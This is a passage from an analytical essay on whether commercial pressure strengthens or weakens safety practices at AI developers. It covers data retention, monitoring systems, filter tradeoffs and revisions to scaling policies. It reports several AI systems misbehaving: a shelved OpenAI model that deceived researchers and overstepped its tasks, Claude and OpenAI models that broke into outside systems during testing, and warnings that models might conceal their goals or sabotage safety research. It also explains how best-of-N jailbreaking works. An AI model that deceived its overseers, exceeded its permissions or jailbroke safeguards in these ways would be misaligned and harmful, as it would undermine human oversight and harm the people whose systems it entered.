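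Relying on AI for that research carries its own risk. Anthropic warned in its share filing that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research", and that a model with the wrong goals could undermine that work or introduce faults into the training of later models. It added that it may become less able to measure how well its models behave as they get better at concealing their objectives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

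Critics see a conflict between these warnings and the business plan. In November 2026 the author Steven Pinker, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin and several Nobel laureates signed a statement calling Anthropic's bid for technological dominance "reckless". Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that publicised the statement, accused Anthropic of warning the public about extinction while privately boasting to investors that self-improving AI is its "competitive advantage" (Future of Life Institute, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

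Anthropic published the plan and the warnings in the same filing, so the charge of secrecy is weak. The charge of inconsistency is harder to answer. Amodei wrote in September that self-improving AI "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", and the next month his company told investors that it might imminently reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. Anthropic could reply that a rival would develop self-improving AI anyway, with less care. But every developer can make the same argument, and none will slow down if they all act on it.

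### The model OpenAI cancelled

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks. These failures were more serious because OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, and people are less likely to notice when an unsupervised agent oversteps.

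GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale about seven weeks later. OpenAI evidently did not abandon its schedule, but it accepted a gap of several weeks when it badly wanted growth. Its run rate at the end of November was roughly $12.5 billion below its own expectations. If that shortfall grew steadily over October and November, OpenAI missed about $1 billion of sales. The cancelled model probably accounts for only part of that, since customers also received its replacement poorly. A more realistic figure may be a few hundred million dollars, or a few percent of a quarter's revenue.

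OpenAI had a commercial reason for the decision. It sells agents that read people's email and make purchases for them, and customers would soon have noticed one that lied or used their apps without permission. The expected harm from an early release was high, and much of it would have fallen on OpenAI. A shortage of computing power does not explain the decision, because the replacement needed chips too. The case is good evidence that a developer will delay a model that would harm its customers, but weaker evidence that it will delay one that would harm only other people.

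### Models for selected customers

Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its restricted model, Mythos, for four months for safety reasons and had turned away Chinese-controlled firms. He was defending Anthropic against its critics, so he had reason to choose flattering examples, but four months is a long delay in a market where prices can halve in three months.

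Scarce computing may have made the restriction cheaper. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, by Epoch AI's count. Suppose a restricted model would otherwise bring in $300 million a month. If the developer has idle chips, it gives up that revenue and saves only about $45 million in running costs, assuming Anthropic's average of 15 cents per dollar of revenue. If all its chips are busy serving customers who pay similar rates, it gives up almost nothing in the short run, because the new model's sales would only have replaced sales of older models.

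Anthropic's losses are therefore hard to estimate. Officials were already discussing Mythos with the company in April, so the four months probably overlapped with the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue more than doubled. The restriction did not stop the company from growing, though wider sales might have sped up that growth or won customers who went to OpenAI instead.

Anthropic's choice of customers fits a concern about misuse much better than a shortage of chips. A company short of chips would normally raise its price or sell to whoever pays most, but Anthropic charged no more for Mythos 5.1 than for Fable 5.1 and selected buyers by who they were. OpenAI charged double for GPT-6 Cyber, which shows that a restricted release can also be a premium product.

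### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 11 days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is using the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

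A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the share filing that Anthropic would not slow down alone. The delay is an exception, and a fairly large sacrifice. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because U.S. developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company about three months ahead of its nearest rival would give up half its lead by waiting six weeks.

The delay costs Anthropic little at first, because it does not affect any model now on sale. The company may even earn money from it if chips set aside for training can serve customers in the meantime. The cost will come in 2027, if a rival's next model arrives first. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's price is weak evidence of why people bought. Amodei has said that he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by January.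 Extending it would be a harder choice than accepting the first six weeks, particularly if OpenAI or Google has released a better model by then.

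## Do customers reward or punish safety measures?

OpenAI had a commercial reason to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers would soon have noticed an agent that lied to them. They would be far less likely to notice if a model helped a stranger plan a biological attack. Whether a safety measure is profitable therefore depends largely on whether customers themselves would be harmed without it.

Private harm falls on the buyer, e.g. when a model leaks a firm's data, gives it wrong answers or deletes its files. External harm falls on outsiders. Suppose a safeguard costs each of a developer's 1,000 business customers $2,000 a year in delays and wrongly refused requests. If it saves each customer $5,000 in losses from leaks, every customer gains $3,000 and will want the safeguard. If it instead prevents $5 million of harm to outsiders, the total benefit and cost are the same, but every customer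 is $2,000 worse off and has a reason to prefer a rival without the safeguard.

Many safeguards protect both the customer and other people. A system that detects a stolen password protects the firm that owns the account and anyone the thief planned to attack. Some customers also care about strangers, as people showed when they deleted ChatGPT after OpenAI's Pentagon deal. But a purchasing manager who pays extra to protect strangers has to justify the expense to an employer that gets little in return.

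### The claim that safety sells

Anthropic has long argued that a careful developer can also succeed commercially, and that its success will make other developers more careful. Its leaders call this a "race to the top". In this account, a developer adopts a safety measure before anyone requires it. Customers, employees or regulators then come to prefer companies that have it, and rivals copy it to keep up. Anthropic describes its safety framework as "a model for industry-wide safety standards".

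Customers can push developers to compete on a safety measure only if they notice it and want it. Security audits qualify, since buyers ask for the reports. Customers probably neither notice nor want tests of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, although employees or regulators may still care about those tests.

Customers may also reward a reputation for safety without checking the safety measures behind it. The State of AI argues that talking about existential risk had very little downside for Anthropic for five years and helped distinguish its products from its rivals'. If so, a developer could earn much of the reward through essays and interviews, which cost far less than delaying a launch.

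### What buyers ask for

Cost was a prominent complaint among business buyers in 2026. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman called the concern about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, a note from the analyst firm Futurum Group, lists reliability, security and business value as the challenges to adoption. Reliability and security are kinds of safety, so the claim that safety sells holds for them. Neither source lists external harm among buyers' concerns, though this doesn't show that buyers ignore it.

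Customers' actions are better evidence, and two events in the summer of 2026 allow a rough comparison. On June 9, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a policy of keeping business customers' data for 30 days. By the next day, Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of the model, according to Reuters, which cited The Verge.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' real computer systems during security testing, Nolan reports. Anthropic's revenue still rose that quarter, though more slowly than before. Mowshowitz lists the data rule among the causes of the slowdown but does not list the incidents.

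Customers reacted within a day to a possible risk to their own secrets but showed no obvious reaction to actual intrusions into other people's systems. They may have had good reasons. The intrusions happened in Anthropic's tests, so customers could reasonably have thought their own systems were safe, and many firms would have needed months to switch providers anyway.

### Why Anthropic keeps Fable data for 30 days

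Before Fable 5, some business customers used Claude under zero data retention, meaning the developer does not keep requests or answers after processing them. They had to give this up to use Fable 5 or its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Nothing changed for consumers, whose data Anthropic already kept.

Anthropic's reason was that some attacks show up only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is about 95%. A filter that checks each request on its own may not detect anything unusual, but with a month of stored requests it can detect that one account sent 300 nearly identical ones.

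Anthropic's employees could read a conversation only if the system had flagged it for potentially serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. The software they used for this prevented copying and recorded each time they opened a conversation. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days, except in rare cases such as a safety investigation.

Many customers still objected. By mid-September Nvidia, Palantir, the government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton and the drug maker Novo Nordisk had limited their use of Fable, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Palantir Restrict Anthropic’s Fable Over Data Retention* (2026). Banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models at all, according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). A bank that lets a new supplier hold its data may have to notify all its customers and rewrite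 contracts.

The security chiefs of the software firm Databricks and the payments firm Stripe endorsed the rule in statements reproduced in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. But Stripe also welcomed a version Anthropic later offered that left the data with the customer.

### How a rival's offer changed the safeguard

OpenAI saw a sales opportunity and promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026) to keep deleting eligible customers' data. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, without the underlying text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the offer with Anthropic's 30-day rule.

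Thirteen days later, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. A customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen passwords or attempts to develop biological or cyber weapons, and alerts the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read the data. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, more than 100 customers helped design the system, and the company talked with a quarter of the Fortune 100. Anthropic does not charge for the system, though customers pay their cloud company for storage.

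By November 23, enterprise customers could keep their prompts and responses on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026). Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default retention period for every Fable model, including Fable 5.2, so headlines about Anthropic dropping its requirement overstate the change.

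The new system keeps most of the protection when the customer is the victim, because a bank that learns of a stolen password will want to act on it. It protects less well against misuse by the customer, since the alert may go to the people responsible. It may also miss an attacker who uses stolen accounts at ten companies, because each company stores only a tenth of the pattern. These weaknesses may matter little if the customers are mostly large banks and hospitals, which are unlikely to be building weapons.

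Anthropic made a larger concession while it was building the system. From September, it let eligible customers use Fable for their own internal work with no data retention. Its filters still checked each of these customers' requests as it arrived, but Anthropic gave up the ability to review their requests over time, which it had called necessary in June.

Mowshowitz's account suggests that the rule cost Anthropic sales, though nobody has published an estimate of how much. One percent of third-quarter revenue was $170 million, so even a small percentage loss would have been expensive.

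The episode gives some support to the idea of a race to the top. OpenAI's earlier safeguard for customers with zero retention judged each interaction separately, and the company began testing a stronger one after Anthropic made the issue prominent. But OpenAI competed by promising to be less intrusive than Anthropic. Customers' objections pushed both companies towards a safeguard that customers could accept, which may not be the one that best protects people who aren't customers.

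### Paying customers who broke the rules

Anthropic also loses money when it cuts off customers who break its rules. It estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policy or commercial terms. Based on the revenue reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), that is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, or about $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion if the same percentages are applied to the first half alone.

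Anthropic did not identify these customers in its share filing. Many may have done nothing dangerous with Claude, because using it from a country where Anthropic does not sell it is also a violation. In *Claude封号简史*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 袁 (2026) infers that users in China supplied a considerable part of the money.

Other reporting makes that plausible. Six of about 30 tenants in one ordinary Beijing office building were selling Chinese customers access to Claude, according to an occupant cited in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* names Ant Financial and ByteDance among the large companies that reportedly got access through foreign subsidiaries, cloud services and other workarounds.

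The best-documented violators are the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses them of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers from more than 16 million exchanges. These campaigns can explain only a small part of the revenue, since each exchange would have had to cost more than $100 to account for $1.7 billion.

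Anthropic expanded its detection of misuse in August and September 2026 and expects the share of its revenue from customers who violate its rules to fall. It warned investors that this could slow revenue growth and that banned customers might return through new accounts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Losing all the violators would reduce revenue about as much as losing one of Anthropic's five largest customers.

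Enforcement had already grown by then. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The number of bans is a poor guide to lost revenue, because one company may spend more than a million casual users combined. About 398,000 users appealed, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 of those bans, roughly one in nine. A developer that enforces its rules more strictly therefore also loses some customers who did nothing wrong.

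A developer earns more in the short run when it is slow to find violators. Anthropic records a sale when it provides the service, so at the estimated rate, each month of delay in catching these customers brought in about $185 million to $260 million. Anthropic still has a commercial reason to catch a rival that copies Claude, because the rival may later sell a cheap imitation. It has much less commercial reason to look for a customer who pays on time and harms only third parties.

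### When a safeguard blocks honest work

Developers lose sales when a model refuses legitimate requests because it cannot tell them from dangerous ones. A programmer who wants to fix a security flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it both begin by asking where it is. Likewise, a vaccine researcher may need to know how a virus escapes the immune system. According to Anthropic, the financial technology firm FIS already tests Anthropic's most advanced models against its own systems. A filter that blocked all security work would hurt defenders like FIS as well as attackers.

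Even an accurate filter blocks more honest people than attackers if attackers are rare. Suppose a model receives a million security questions, of which 100 come from attackers. The table compares a strict filter with a looser one.

| | Strict filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks it stops | 99% | 80% |
| Share of honest questions it blocks | 1% | 0.1% |
| Attacks that get through | 1 | 20 |
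| Honest questions blocked | 9,999 | about 1,000 |

The looser filter would please customers by giving them about 9,000 more answers. It would also let through 19 more attacks, mostly on people who are not the developer's customers and whose losses do not appear in its accounts. If one of those attacks shut down a hospital, keeping the strict filter would have been worth annoying customers.

Developers have looked for ways to avoid this choice. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 at the start of July 2026, after a standoff with the Trump administration. It then began using an older model, Opus 4.8, to handle requests that triggered its security controls (Crosman, 2026, *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger*). A customer whose honest question triggers the controls can still get an answer from the less capable model. This keeps some sales that refusals would lose, though customers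 who pay for the best model may not be satisfied with an older one.

Developers can also serve specialists by vetting them for access to models with fewer safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. A large bank or drug company can get approval to use Mythos more easily than a two-person security firm, so the small firm may have to use a model that blocks part of its work. OpenAI charges double for its own restricted security model, which suggests that some approved buyers will pay extra for fewer refusals.

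### Can insurers and regulators make buyers care?

A buyer will care about harm to outsiders if it has to pay for that harm. Suppose a company's use of an AI agent carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $500 million in damage to other people. The expected damage is $50,000 a year. If the company is legally liable and fully insured, its insurer will charge at least that much. A safer model that halved the risk could save the company $25,000 a year, and the developer could charge more for that model.

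This works only if the insurer covers the risk and can tell which model is safer. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for U.S. insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A company with such an exclusion bears the loss itself, which may make a rich company more careful. But a company with $20 million of assets cannot lose more than $20 million, so its expected loss is only $2,000 a year. Halving the risk is worth $1,000 to that company, although it would still be worth $25,000 to outsiders.

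The largest risks may be uninsurable. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be more than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. A customer's insurance would not cover many such incidents anyway, because the customer would not be liable. A bank that uses a model for paperwork owes nothing if a stranger uses the same model to build a biological weapon, so the bank's insurer has no reason to ask how the developer tests for biological risks.

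Auditors and sector regulators have so far made buyers care mainly about data protection. The banks that worked with Anthropic wanted audit logs, control of the encryption keys and their own staff to review alerts, partly because rules limit who may see certain information. These demands protect the banks' clients, who are not parties to the contract with the developer, so regulation can make buyers care about harm to others. But in this case the same rules also led banks to resist a safeguard against weapons and cyberattacks. A bank regulator could ask for evidence that client data is protected and that the model has safeguards against such misuse. The federal purchasing clause comes closer to this, since it lets agencies test a model's safety and requires notice when a developer weakens its guardrails.

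### Which kinds of safety the market pays for

Customers pay for safety measures that protect them and that they can check. Data security is the clearest case, because buyers explicitly ask for it, limit their use when they don't get it, and get developers to make changes. They also have good reason to pay for accurate answers and for agents that stay within their permissions, although they may not discover a fault until it has harmed them.

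Customers will also accept safeguards that protect other people if the burden on them is very small. Anthropic's new monitoring system is free and leaves the data with the customer, and it also catches stolen passwords. Better engineering can therefore make some safeguards commercially viable, which gives developers a good reason to invest in it.

Customers pay little or nothing for safeguards that protect only other people and give the buyer less access, less privacy or fewer useful answers. Examples include testing for biological risks, turning away dangerous customers who pay well, and refusing ambiguous requests. A developer that takes these measures has to accept lower profits unless the law requires its rivals to take them too.

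## Have safety commitments weakened under commercial pressure?

Customers pay little for tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so developers have mostly promised such tests voluntarily. Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three have since rewritten their frameworks, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each loosened an important promise because of what rivals might do.

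### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the safety levels of biology laboratories. An ASL-2 model showed early signs of dangerous abilities. An ASL-3 model could substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. It therefore needed stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling" or delay the release of new models if they advanced faster than its safeguards.

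Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it said that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government, called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

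The wording changed in stages:

| Version | On pausing | On rivals |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Will pause or delay whenever safeguards fall behind | Their dangerous models are no excuse |
| May 2025 | "We will pause training" if a new model needs ASL-3 security that is not ready | Might lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | Commits to delay in two situations, both of which depend on rivals | "Cannot commit" to industry-wide standards alone |
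| July 2026 | Same two situations, but "would strongly consider pausing" in others | Same as February |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) already had an exception for rivals, in a footnote that required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall risk and press the U.S. government to regulate. The rewrite that drew attention, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), made dependence on rivals the general rule.

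Anthropic has committed to delaying a "highly capable" model in two situations. It at first defined such a model as one able to compress two years of AI progress into one year. The first situation is when Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. Neither commitment applies when Anthropic is level with a rival whose safeguards are weak. Commercial pressure would be strongest in that case, which is likely to arise because U.S. developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

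### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason is the collective action problem from the race models. It argues that if one developer paused development to build safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

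In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) added three more reasons. First, models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it also could not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly and now put competitiveness first. Third, one company might be unable to build some safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND has described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

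Anthropic also reported successes. It said that the old policy had led it to build better filters for weapons-related requests, that it had put ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025 at reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months.

Outside readers credited Anthropic for its candour. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments" but that admitting this is better than silently breaking them later. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, also value the honesty but worry that other developers could use it as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

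### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI made its most disputed change on April 15, 2025. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It gave shifts in the frontier landscape as the reason and set itself four conditions. It would first:

- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed;
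- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm; and
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

The third condition is weaker than it sounds. Suppose 1,000 people want help with an attack, and a rival's unguarded model already gives it to all of them. OpenAI then loosens its own filter so that it stops 50% of them instead of 95%. OpenAI could truthfully say that it had not increased the overall risk, because all of them could already get help, and its filter would still be better than the rival's. But if the rival later adds effective safeguards, 500 people could still get help from OpenAI's model, instead of 50. Loosening the filter would have cancelled much of the benefit of the rival's safeguards unless OpenAI promptly tightened it again.

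The clause has a reasonable defence. If attackers can go elsewhere, a safeguard may block honest users without stopping any attacks. OpenAI also promises to announce any adjustment, so outsiders can see when it uses the clause, which they could not do if it quietly tested less. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause immediately, and The Decoder noted that it came shortly after reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews.

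Since February 2025, Google DeepMind's framework has included a similar proviso, under which the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

### Smaller changes

Several smaller revisions also loosened or narrowed promises. Most of the Anthropic examples come from the change log in the July 2026 version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

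| Date | Old commitment | New commitment | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic | Test models every three months | Test every six months | Frequent deadlines left too little time for better tests |
| March 2025, Anthropic | Define the next level's danger tests before building models at the current level | Review all thresholds whenever safeguards are upgraded | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
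| April 2025, OpenAI | Track persuasion as a severe risk | Handle persuasion through product rules | The framework should cover only risks that meet five criteria |
| May 2025, Anthropic | ASL-3 security excludes only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state | It excludes all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | The main danger is misuse by many users, not theft by a few employees |
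| July 2026, Anthropic | Show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance | Show them to at least 200 employees | Some information is too sensitive for a growing company to share widely |

Other commitments grew stricter:

- In April 2025, OpenAI added reports on how well its safeguards work to its existing reports on what its models can do.
- In February 2026, Anthropic began requiring itself to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers, according to its policy page.
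- Also in April 2026, Google DeepMind added new capability levels to track and raised its security standard to cover insiders and well-funded criminal groups. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls this an improvement but finds the new section on governance thin.

Overall, the companies now promise more reporting and less restraint than they used to. Reporting costs them less than pausing would, although a frank report can embarrass a company and give regulators something to act on.

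### OpenAI reaches its own limit

In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "Critical" ability in cyberattacks, the highest level in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's development, expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. This was less than a full halt, but OpenAI had only failed to rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, not confirmed it. GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September.

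OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites an incident in which the company's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as a reason to act. OpenAI halted its largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, and gave no date for resuming it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI now considers its original framework obsolete for models that can hack on their own. The framework seems to have influenced the costly decision to halt the run, but the break-in makes it hard to say how much.

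### What explains the changes?

Developers could have reason to loosen a safety rule if new tests showed that models were safer than people feared. Better evidence about risk may explain the narrower rule on insiders, which rests on an argument about who is likely to attack. But Anthropic dropped its promise to pause while saying that it could no longer show that the biological risk was low, so better evidence cannot explain that change.

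Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because some early promises were unworkable. A company writing rules in 2023 for models several generations away was bound to get some wrong. But Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not build the safeguards in time, so the old policy already covered the possibility that they would prove impossible. Pausing became unacceptable to Anthropic only because other developers would not pause too, so this explanation for the rewrite depends on competition.

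Politics probably influenced Anthropic's rewrite less through political hostility than through the lack of regulation. Anthropic published the rewrite on February 24, 2026, the day Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. But the person who led the rewrite had been pushing for it for about a year, since before the dispute began, and two days later Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand. If the government had regulated every developer, Anthropic would not have had its main reason for the change.

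That leaves competition, which could have worked through either of two motives. A company that wanted only revenue would drop a promise that might keep its best model off the market. A company that wanted only safety would drop it too, and in the same words, if it believed it had to stay at the frontier to do any good.

Google could fund a delay from its advertising profits, yet its safety framework also depends on what other developers do. This is partial evidence that fear of falling behind matters more than an urgent need for cash. Internal forecasts of what a pause would cost, and board papers showing whether anyone relied on them, would be much better evidence. If rivals accepted binding limits, that would also test companies' motives, because a company that dropped its promise only out of fear of careless rivals should then restore it.

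The timing of the smaller changes is some evidence that commercial pressure played a part. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard the month it first had to apply it. In July 2026 it revised its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, so that steady overall progress no longer crosses the threshold, even if AI tools make that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Three months later, the company told investors that it might soon reach the threshold. A company trying to avoid its own rules would loosen them just before they applied, but honest staff also find most of a rule's faults when they first have to use it.

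The evidence of commercial pressure is clearer for data retention. Anthropic's 2023 policy said it would keep requests to ASL-3 models for at least 30 days, possibly in the customer's own cloud account, with possible exceptions for low-risk uses. In 2026 Anthropic relaxed its retention rule for Fable after customers objected and OpenAI made a competing offer. There is no similar record of customer complaints and concessions behind the change on pausing.

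Anthropic's conduct under the looser policy also complicates the charge that the company weakened on safety. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which its written commitments do not appear to have required. A voluntary delay still gives outsiders less assurance than a promised one, because they cannot count on Anthropic to delay again.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier* is an open letter from employees of several AI companies, not a company policy. It is often associated with Anthropic, whose staff supplied 533 of its 1,134 signatures as of July 28, 2026. OpenAI's staff supplied 330 and Google's 191, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter.

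The letter asks the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). Its signers want society to be able to slow down later, which they call "the option to buy time" (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026), but they do not demand an immediate stop.

Anthropic set out its position in June in *When AI builds itself*. It wants AI companies, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin to build their successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Other developers must join for the reason given in the February rewrite. If Anthropic stopped for six months while a rival three months behind kept working at the same pace, the rival would finish three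 months before Anthropic. The world would get the dangerous model only three months later than if Anthropic had carried on, and from a company that had not stopped to make it safe.

A company gives up little by offering to slow down on a condition that nobody expects to be met. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares only days before it published the essay. But a company that sincerely wanted to slow down and was afraid of falling behind its rivals would make the same offer. Its efforts to bring about the condition, such as lobbying for laws that would bind the company, are a better guide to whether it is sincere.

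### Staff who left

Jacob Coxon trained new models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned on September 8, 2026, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives" (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger had more to lose than Coxon by saying so, because he still worked there. He judged current models to be low-risk, so his concern was about where development is heading.

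David Robinson's account bears more directly on commercial pressure. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit. In an October 3 essay in *The Atlantic*, he wrote that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI moved from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

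Robinson traced the problem to OpenAI's habit of releasing a product, finding its faults and then improving the guardrails. He wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Both statements can be true, since a company can improve its guardrails after every failure and still have failures.

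People who resign in protest are not representative of staff, and neither man published records that would let outsiders check his account. But Robinson worked on the reports that accompany a launch, so he was well placed to see how deadlines affect them. If he is right, a company can have less time to follow its framework even when the wording has not changed.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged safety-minded employees to resign. Resignations deprive a developer of scarce skills and the credibility of respected safety researchers, but they also leave launch decisions to colleagues who worry less about safety. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests, which required people to run them and report the results honestly. Bengio's advice therefore makes the most sense for employees whose managers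 ignore their warnings.

### Laws that bind rivals too

If a law requires every developer to have the same safeguard, a careful developer no longer loses business by having it, because customers cannot avoid the safeguard by switching to a competitor.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to TensorFeed. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. A company may change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

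New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These sums are tiny for the companies involved. At their third-quarter pace, OpenAI earns $1 million in about 13 minutes and Anthropic in about eight. Anthropic would earn enough to pay even a $3 million penalty in 23 minutes. A developer that stood to lose $220 million by delaying a model for three months, as in the earlier example, would save money by breaking its framework and paying the fine. The publicity, and the use that private plaintiffs could make of a proven violation, might deter it more than the fine.

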